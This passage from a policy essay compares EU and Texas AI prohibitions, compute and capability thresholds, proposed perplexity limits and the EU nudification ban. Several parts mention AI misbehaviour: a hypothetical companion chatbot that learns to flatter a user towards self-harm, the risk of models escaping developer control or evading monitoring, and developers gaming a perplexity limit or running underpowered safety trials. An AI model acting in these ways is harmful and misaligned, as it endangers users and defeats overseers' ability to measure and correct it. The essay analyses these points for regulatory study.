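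The requirement of significant harm keeps the effect branch from covering every persuasive system. The Commission's examples of lawful systems include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because their discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The Commission also considers what the provider could reasonably have foreseen and what it did in response. In practice, the effect branch therefore resembles a negligence rule, under which a careful provider has a good defence.

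### The Texas Act

Texas took a different course with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026. It defines an AI system in much the same way as the EU's Act, but its main prohibitions depend on intent. The enrolled text, which is the final version that both chambers passed, has these wordings:

- **Manipulation.** Nobody may develop or deploy a system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit self-harm, harm others or engage in crime.
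- **Constitutional rights.** Nobody may develop or deploy a system "with the sole intent" that it infringe a person's rights under the US Constitution.
- **Discrimination.** Nobody may develop or deploy a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", such as a race, sex or religion.
- **Sexual material.** Nobody may develop or distribute a system "with the sole intent of producing" child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, or of helping to produce or distribute them. Nobody may "intentionally develop or distribute" a chatbot that holds sexual conversations while posing as a child.
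- **Social scoring.** Government bodies may not use AI "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" that results or may result in certain kinds of unfair treatment or a breach of rights.

The social scoring rule is only partly based on intent, because the government body must intend to produce the score but need not intend the unfair treatment. This Act does not ban private companies from scoring people, whereas the EU's ban covers them too.

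"Sole intent" is a very hard test to meet. Suppose a developer builds an app that digitally undresses people in photographs and adds a feature for trying on swimwear. If the developer can show that it seriously intended both uses, then making illegal deepfakes was not its only intent and, read literally, the prohibition doesn't apply. A court might disregard a token second feature, but it would find a real one harder to disregard. The EU's amended Article 5 avoids this gap because its prohibition doesn't depend on whether the provider also had innocent aims.

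### Disparate impact

Under the Act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it.

Suppose an employer uses AI to sort job applications from 400 men and 400 women. The software recommends 120 of the men but only 60 of the women because it learned from past hiring decisions to mark down career breaks, which more of the women had taken. These figures alone would not establish a violation of the Texas Act. If the attorney general also found an email showing that a manager decided to keep the software because it screened out mothers, the figures could support that evidence.

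In the law firm article *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025) write that the Act "expressly eliminates" disparate impact as a theory of discrimination. This slightly overstates the rule, because the words "by itself" still allow disparate impact as supporting evidence. The prohibition may also add little to existing law. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, with or without AI.

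### Enforcement and penalties in Texas

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act's prohibitions. People who are harmed can file a complaint on the attorney general's website but cannot sue under the Act. State agencies may impose additional sanctions of up to $100,000 on businesses and professionals they license if a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended the sanctions.

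Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general may not sue. Otherwise a court can impose these civil penalties:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the company could have cured
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it could not have cured
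- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

At the top daily rate, a violation that continued for a year would cost $14.6 million. The EU's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be €350 million.

Under the Texas Act, a company is not liable if "another person uses" its system in a prohibited manner, which reflects the same reasoning as Perault's hammer argument. A company can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

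### How the Texas bill became narrower

The Act began as a much broader bill. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Legislature adopted Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149)*, legislators introduced the first version on 23 December 2024. That version, House Bill 1709, followed laws in Colorado and the EU. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care against discrimination, intentional or not. It would also have required deployers to carry out impact assessments.

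The sponsors replaced the earlier bill with House Bill 149 in March 2025. The House passed the new bill in April, the legislature adopted it on 1 June, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June. The final Act dropped the high-risk category. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* notes that the Act does not sort systems by risk or attach duties to decisions about employment, housing, lending or healthcare. Ackie and colleagues found that most of the remaining compliance work falls on government bodies and very little on private businesses.

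The Act still contains some language from the older approach. Its stated aims include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". It also presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", which looks like a leftover from the first draft because nothing else in the chapter mentions a duty of reasonable care.

Because the narrowed law depends on intent, it also does little about harm that companies cause inadvertently. Yet the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* reports testimony about this kind of harm, from AI systems that may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions".

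### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, an app that people talk to as they would to a friend. The company trains it on users' ratings, and users tend to rate a reply highly if it agrees with them. Nobody at the company wants anyone to get hurt. An unhappy man of 30 tells the chatbot every night that he is thinking of cutting himself. Over several weeks its replies become more approving of the idea and it tells him that nobody else understands him, and eventually he cuts himself.

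Under the EU's point (a), the first condition is met because the company has put the system on the market. The second condition requires a manipulative technique. The European Commission's examples include a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulation on its own. Weeks of flattery that isolates the user would probably qualify. A single stray reply would be a weaker case because it is hard to call one sentence a technique.

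The company would contest the third condition most, arguing that the man was already unhappy and might have hurt himself anyway. Recital 29 partly supports this argument, because the company is not responsible for distortion that comes from outside the system and that it could not have foreseen. But a company that sells friendship to lonely people can foresee that some of them will talk about self-harm. The fourth condition is easily met, because the Commission counts systems that incite self-harm as reaching the threshold of significant harm.

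The outcome then depends largely on the company's precautions. If it had tested the chatbot on simulated conversations with distressed users and built in a referral to a crisis line, but these precautions failed in this conversation, a regulator following the guidelines would probably find no breach. If the company had done none of this, the regulator could probably fine it. If the user were 14, point (b) might also apply because of their age. Loneliness alone would not bring an adult under point (b), since the Commission does not regard it as a social or economic situation.

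In Texas, the company has not broken the Act, even if it took no precautions, because it never "intentionally aimed" to encourage self-harm. If its staff read complaints about such conversations and left the chatbot unchanged because users spend so much time on it, the attorney general could argue that the company had made the result one of its aims. The company would reply that it was aiming at longer conversations, and that knowing about a harm is different from aiming at it, a reading that the Act's wording favours. The man could not sue under the Act, but he could still try to sue under ordinary law on negligence or defective products.

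The Texas Act also prohibits releasing a chatbot in order to drive people to suicide, even if the chatbot is so clumsy that nobody could take it seriously. The EU's Act doesn't cover this case, because the chatbot is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, as point (a) requires.

### Are the terms too vague for the fines?

A company should be able to tell in advance what a law forbids if breaking it can cost 7 per cent of the company's turnover. Article 5 of the EU AI Act makes this difficult because, as the European Commission acknowledges, the Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "purposefully manipulative techniques", "deceptive techniques", "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm". The Commission's guidelines allow a companion app to use a humanlike personality to keep users engaged, but not in a way that is likely to cause seriously harmful dependency. An engineer cannot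 tell from this how affectionate the app may be, or how often it may message people who have stopped using it.

Different regulators may also draw that boundary differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as "highly fragmented and decentralized" and aims to identify where the prohibitions lack clarity. *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* (2025), by Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers Evans and Nance, still listed unanswered questions a month after the guidelines came out.

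The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted general wording, even in criminal law, if people can work out what it forbids with a lawyer's help, and it expects more of professionals than of ordinary citizens. In its guidelines, the European Commission supplies some of the missing detail by borrowing from older law. For "material distortion", it looks to the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, under which courts ask whether a practice is likely to affect the decisions of an average consumer. For "significant harm", it cites two judgments on nature conservation, one of them about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea. From such sources it draws a list of factors: how severe the harm is, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible.

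These borrowed concepts help more in some cases than in others. The average consumer is a sensible standard for an advertisement that a million people see, but it is less useful for a chatbot that adapts to one person. For such a chatbot, the Commission would let regulators consider the particular individual instead. That is fairer to the victim but makes the result harder for the company to predict. *Prohibited practices*, guidance for companies from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise states that Article 5 "requires a case-by-case assessment".

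In its guidelines, the Commission promises to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high, but it interprets "purposefully manipulative" broadly enough to include manipulation that no person chose. These passages are in tension, and a company's lawyer could rely on either.

Requiring intent reduces the vagueness, which is probably the best argument for the Texas wording. The US Supreme Court observed in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a requirement of intent can make a vague law fairer, because people are less likely to break it without realising. A Texas company that has no wish to encourage self-harm doesn't need to know exactly where encouragement begins. It would also have 60 days to correct any violation before the attorney general could sue. Under the EU Act, intent or negligence is a factor in setting the fine, so a company that misjudges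 the boundary in good faith may be fined less but can still be in breach.

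## The case for compute thresholds and capability lists

With a compute threshold, companies avoid the guesswork of Article 5, and regulators don't have to prove intent. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They judged training compute the best measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention, but not for deciding what to do about them.

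The case for compute thresholds and capability lists starts with harm that developers don't intend. A model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent is dangerous even if its developer only wanted to help chemistry students. Heim and Koessler also worry about models that pursue goals their developers never wanted, and about ordinary mistakes by models that many people rely on. An intent rule like the Texas Act's does little to address any of these cases.

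The purpose of a general-purpose model is also hard to state at the time of training. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can describe the intended use in a manual, but the developer of a general-purpose model can say only that customers will use it for whatever they can do with text, code and images. Someone may discover the most dangerous use a year later. If the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) by then, people may already have copies that no one can recall.

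Regulators tend to learn a product's purposes and effects after release, because these mostly become clear from how people use it. But a developer can estimate training compute before training and calculate it before release, and companies that rent out chips can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute thresholds suited the first years of large language models. Developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This took scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators could see who was scaling up. They could also predict roughly how capable the next model would be by using "scaling laws", the statistical regularities that link compute to how well a model predicts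 text.

### Estimating training compute

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer first runs the model forwards to predict it. This takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts). The computer then works backwards to find out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

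training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model of 400 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (released in 2024), on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only 36 per cent of the 10^26 that California and New York use. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

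An outsider can check the declared figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 per cent of their rated speed, the example model would take about 475,000 chip-weeks, or almost 24 weeks on 20,000 chips. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, could tell whether a declared figure was badly wrong.

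The calculation is different for a "mixture of experts" model, where each token passes through only part of the network and only the parameters in that part count. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

It is more difficult to decide whether a threshold should count compute used after pretraining. Developers now put models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave such work out because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. That advice is now harder to defend, since the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

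Both the EU and California count the later stages of training. If the example model generates 21 trillion tokens of attempted answers during reinforcement learning and then trains on all of them, this adds 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, because generating takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6. The total is then 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's line, although pretraining alone left the model well below it.

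### What the thresholds in force require

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027) all use compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft |
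| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model above the line; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; with annual revenue over $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, and annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

With pretraining alone, the example model triggers only the European duties. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, and can then continue without waiting for permission.

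None of these laws bans a model just for exceeding the threshold. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only if an evaluation of that model raises serious concern about systemic risk. The threshold doesn't settle a model's classification in the EU either, since a provider can contest it and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

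SB 53 can stop a release indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework rules out releasing a model with a certain dangerous capability, releasing one is illegal in California. But the developer chooses that limit, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

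### Is compute too crude?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a passage in which she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". It also lists several ways a model can be more capable than its training compute suggests. For example, users can give the model more computing time to think before it answers. A developer can also train it to imitate a stronger model, a method called distillation, which needs far less compute than building the stronger model did.

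Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that the measure leaves out small specialised systems. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, running on modest hardware. The formula above is only a rough guide here, since it was made for language models, but it implies that a model with 10 million parameters would need about 170 quadrillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is over 11,000 times as many as the 400-billion-parameter model, so no plausible compute threshold would catch a model this small. They also describe *Zhousidun*, a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

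These examples count more against American export controls, which Gupta and Reddie mainly address, than against the laws in the table. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, whatever their size. A better example for civilian law is the drug-discovery model that Urbina and colleagues used to propose poisons, a narrow tool that a rule about very large language models would not cover.

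Thresholds also cover large models that pose little danger. A company could spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a system that only translates between languages, and a compute threshold would treat it the same as a model that used as much compute and writes malicious software. More training also doesn't reliably make a model more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

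Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk", but they reply that Hooker misjudged what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter, then test the models it catches and use the results to decide which safeguards each one needs. Tested abilities would be a better guide to danger, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a first filter has to work early and with little effort.

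This answer works well for the translation system, which would go through some unnecessary tests and then go on sale. It is much weaker for models that the filter misses, because they never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler would leave dangerous low-compute systems partly to other laws. A legislature can also set lower thresholds for particular kinds of model, as a since-repealed US order did for models trained mainly on biological data.

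Compute thresholds now miss some leading general-purpose models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer with a model above the threshold has to publish a framework, but it does not have to publish a release report for a new model below the threshold, however capable.

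McCandlish concluded that 10^26 FLOPs is too high to serve as the only test, and he wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research. Anthropic has recommended a line of 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The lower line would probably bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, which makes the recommendation more credible than a rival's would be.

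Gupta and Reddie also object on political grounds. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that used chip performance and training compute to control AI exports. Within four months it announced the framework's withdrawal, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials had never defined the "weaponization" they feared, so the debate turned into bargaining over industrial competitiveness. Trade policy would probably have led to such bargaining however the term was defined. Still, a legislator asked to raise a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 needs to know what harm the lower threshold was meant to prevent, and can't learn that from the number alone.

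Their own definition of weaponization covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict or materially help with either. Capability alone is enough because, they argue, intent is hard to prove and waiting for evidence of it prevents little. The definition needs narrowing before anyone uses it in a ban. A program that plans military supply routes very well could give an army an asymmetric advantage, and a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team has the "immediate capability" to find them for a thief.

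### Lists of dangerous capabilities

A capability list comes closer to the danger than a FLOP count does. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or cause such accidents
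- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. For each risk, they set measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The compute threshold brings a developer into this process, and the tiers then help decide what the developer does.

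SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by both the scale of harm and a list of model behaviors. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

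The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. Without that exclusion, a model could count as dangerous for repeating a chemistry textbook. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but it does not forbid catastrophic risk as such.

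The state leaves the detailed thresholds to the companies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. A model at that level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which includes helping experts create dangerous new threats, would also need safeguards during development.

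These levels work as conditional limits, since a company must have the safeguards in place before it proceeds. They are also narrower than most people would guess, because a model that only makes an experienced weapons chemist somewhat faster doesn't necessarily reach the "High" level.

### From a test result to a threshold crossing

Words like "meaningful help" don't tell a tester when to raise the alarm. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how much a developer has to settle first. The team, mostly from Amazon, wanted to measure "uplift", the improvement in a non-expert's attack plan that comes from using a model instead of public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

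They began by defining a non-expert, which for chemistry meant someone who had passed at least one college-level course in the subject but had no degree in it. They limited the attacks to ones meant to cause at least 100 casualties and listed the stages each plan should cover, such as obtaining materials, production and delivery.

They then divided the participants into three groups. One planned an attack with only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Comparing the groups let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

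Experts graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them. The model crossed the threshold only if the improvement was statistically significant and large enough to matter. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in every field, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. If the threshold had been "gives expert-level instructions", the model would have crossed it far more widely.

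The number of participants in a trial can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In a hypothetical trial, experts give plans written without the model an average 30 per cent chance of success and plans written with it 38 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. With 40 people per group, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/40 + 1/40), or about 4.5 points. The 8-point gap is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off of about 2, so the model does not cross the threshold. If each group had 80 people, the standard error would fall to 3.2 points and the same gap would be 2.5 standard errors, enough for the model to cross it.

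A developer that wanted to avoid finding a danger could therefore run a small trial. An early study by the research organisation RAND had only 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. It found no significant difference between the two groups, but a trial that small could easily miss a real one.

The alternative is to treat an inconclusive trial as crossing the threshold, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A law that relies on capability tests should specify how to treat an inconclusive result and should match the test to the harm. For example, an attack designed to injure 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but too small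 for the Amazon team's study.

### Proposals to turn a line into a limit

Some proposals would go further and forbid developers to exceed a threshold at all. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race towards AI far more capable than humans, drafted a treaty that takes this approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens would just reach the cap. The 400-billion-parameter example would use 36 times as much compute as the cap allows.

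The defence that a threshold is only a first filter does not apply here, because the draft would ban models above the cap without a second-stage test. The drafters accept that this would outlaw many harmless models because they think the alternative could be human extinction. A reader who thinks the risk is much lower will find that hard to justify. The cap becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods. backslashN considered Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for such agreements, because unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

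In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would rely on a regulator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Limiting the growth of capabilities requires an agreed way to measure them, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how to do so.

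### Perplexity as a speed limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

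Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the general idea, calling for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

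If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the new model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would be the same, so a perplexity limit would still apply. For this reason, an employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

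Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives scores for OpenAI's models on a measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

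| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own graph supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to train models with a loss much lower than GPT-4's, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in that period. The same limit would be much more restrictive today, because loss has fallen substantially since GPT-5.3.

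Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious objection to limiting pretraining alone, though companies were already expanding reinforcement learning without such a limit.

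His remaining objection is that the measure is easy to game, since a developer could change its training methods in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it probability zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual choice of training data was a trick or a sincere experiment.

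Companies' figures are hard to compare even when they are reported honestly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second model looks far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

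Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in their largest runs. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They still favour a limit on perplexity, because a delay is useful even if some of it is lost later and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They would much prefer to combine it with limits on research into pretraining methods.

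Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are much harder to measure, and they bring back the disputes about thresholds and sample sizes that using a single number was supposed to avoid.

Pachocki did not name anyone to judge whether a company had crossed the line, and Larsen and colleagues support the proposal only if a reasonable third party does so. The proposal is a voluntary agreement between companies, but it could have some legal force in California, where a large developer that wrote a perplexity limit into its published framework would have to follow it or risk a million-dollar penalty. That penalty is unlikely to deter a company of OpenAI's size, and the company could still rewrite the framework.

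## The case for banning foreseeable misuse without safeguards

Limits on compute or perplexity apply to a model no matter how carefully its developer guards against abuse. Two companies might train the same image model on the same data, with neither wanting anyone to misuse it. One tests the model with requests to undress people and blocks such requests, while the other never checks. Capability and purpose definitions both treat the two companies alike, although only the second has exposed strangers to an obvious danger. The EU's newest prohibition largely rests instead on the view that a company should answer for harm it could foresee and did not adequately guard against.

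Courts have long judged accidents this way. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Under it, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose a filter would cost an image service €200,000 a year and prevent 4,000 abusive pictures, or €50 per picture. The average picture surely does more than €50 of harm, so the service should install the filter. The AI Act doesn't use Hand's formula, but a duty to take "reasonable" measures lends itself to the same kind of comparison.

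This approach works well against the abuse of general-purpose tools, because a provider can stop thousands of abusers with one filter, while the police have to find them one at a time. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that the EU should ban image systems that lack reasonable safeguards, not image generation in general. They also opposed holding a provider liable for every conceivable use of its product.

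### The Grok scandal

From late December 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of real people. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports millions of images, while the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, some showing minors. In January the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X and Grok. After worldwide outrage, X blocked Grok from undressing real people. Since X could add this block afterwards, it could probably have added it before the misuse began, and a rule requiring safeguards is meant for such cases.

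The February 2026 *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, which had 61 signatories, expressed particular concern about image generators built into widely used social media platforms.

### From the Spanish proposal to the final text

The EU was already amending the AI Act when the scandal broke, through a Commission proposal called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was mainly meant to simplify the Act and postpone some of its deadlines. Spain and France asked for a new prohibition in a working document dated 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which went to the member states a day later, still did not change Article 5.

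Both countries tried again later that month, and the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) gives their wording. Spain called its proposal a "red line" and borrowed the formula from the Act's ban on manipulation. The proposal covered systems that depict identifiable people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" without explicit consent, but only if the systems had the objective or the effect "of creating the false appearance" that the people were really there, and caused or were reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

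The Spanish text was broad, since "otherwise private contexts" could include a fake photograph of a politician in a hospital bed. But it was also oddly narrow, because a nudification app that stamped every picture "made by AI" could argue that it created no false appearance, even though the victim would still suffer. The text had no exception for providers with good safeguards.

France proposed banning systems "designed to" generate or alter sexually explicit content without consent, and systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the event and that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers the spread of such material but not its creation. But that wording would have exempted most general-purpose tools, probably including Grok.

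Other governments mostly supported the aim but had concerns about the execution. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Belgium didn't want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Finland opposed any addition that could push adoption closer to August 2026, when companies would otherwise have to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

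The European Parliament's research service reports that the Council nevertheless added bans on both kinds of material when it agreed its position on 13 March (EPRS, 2026). Parliament adopted its own amendments the same month by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the nudification ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

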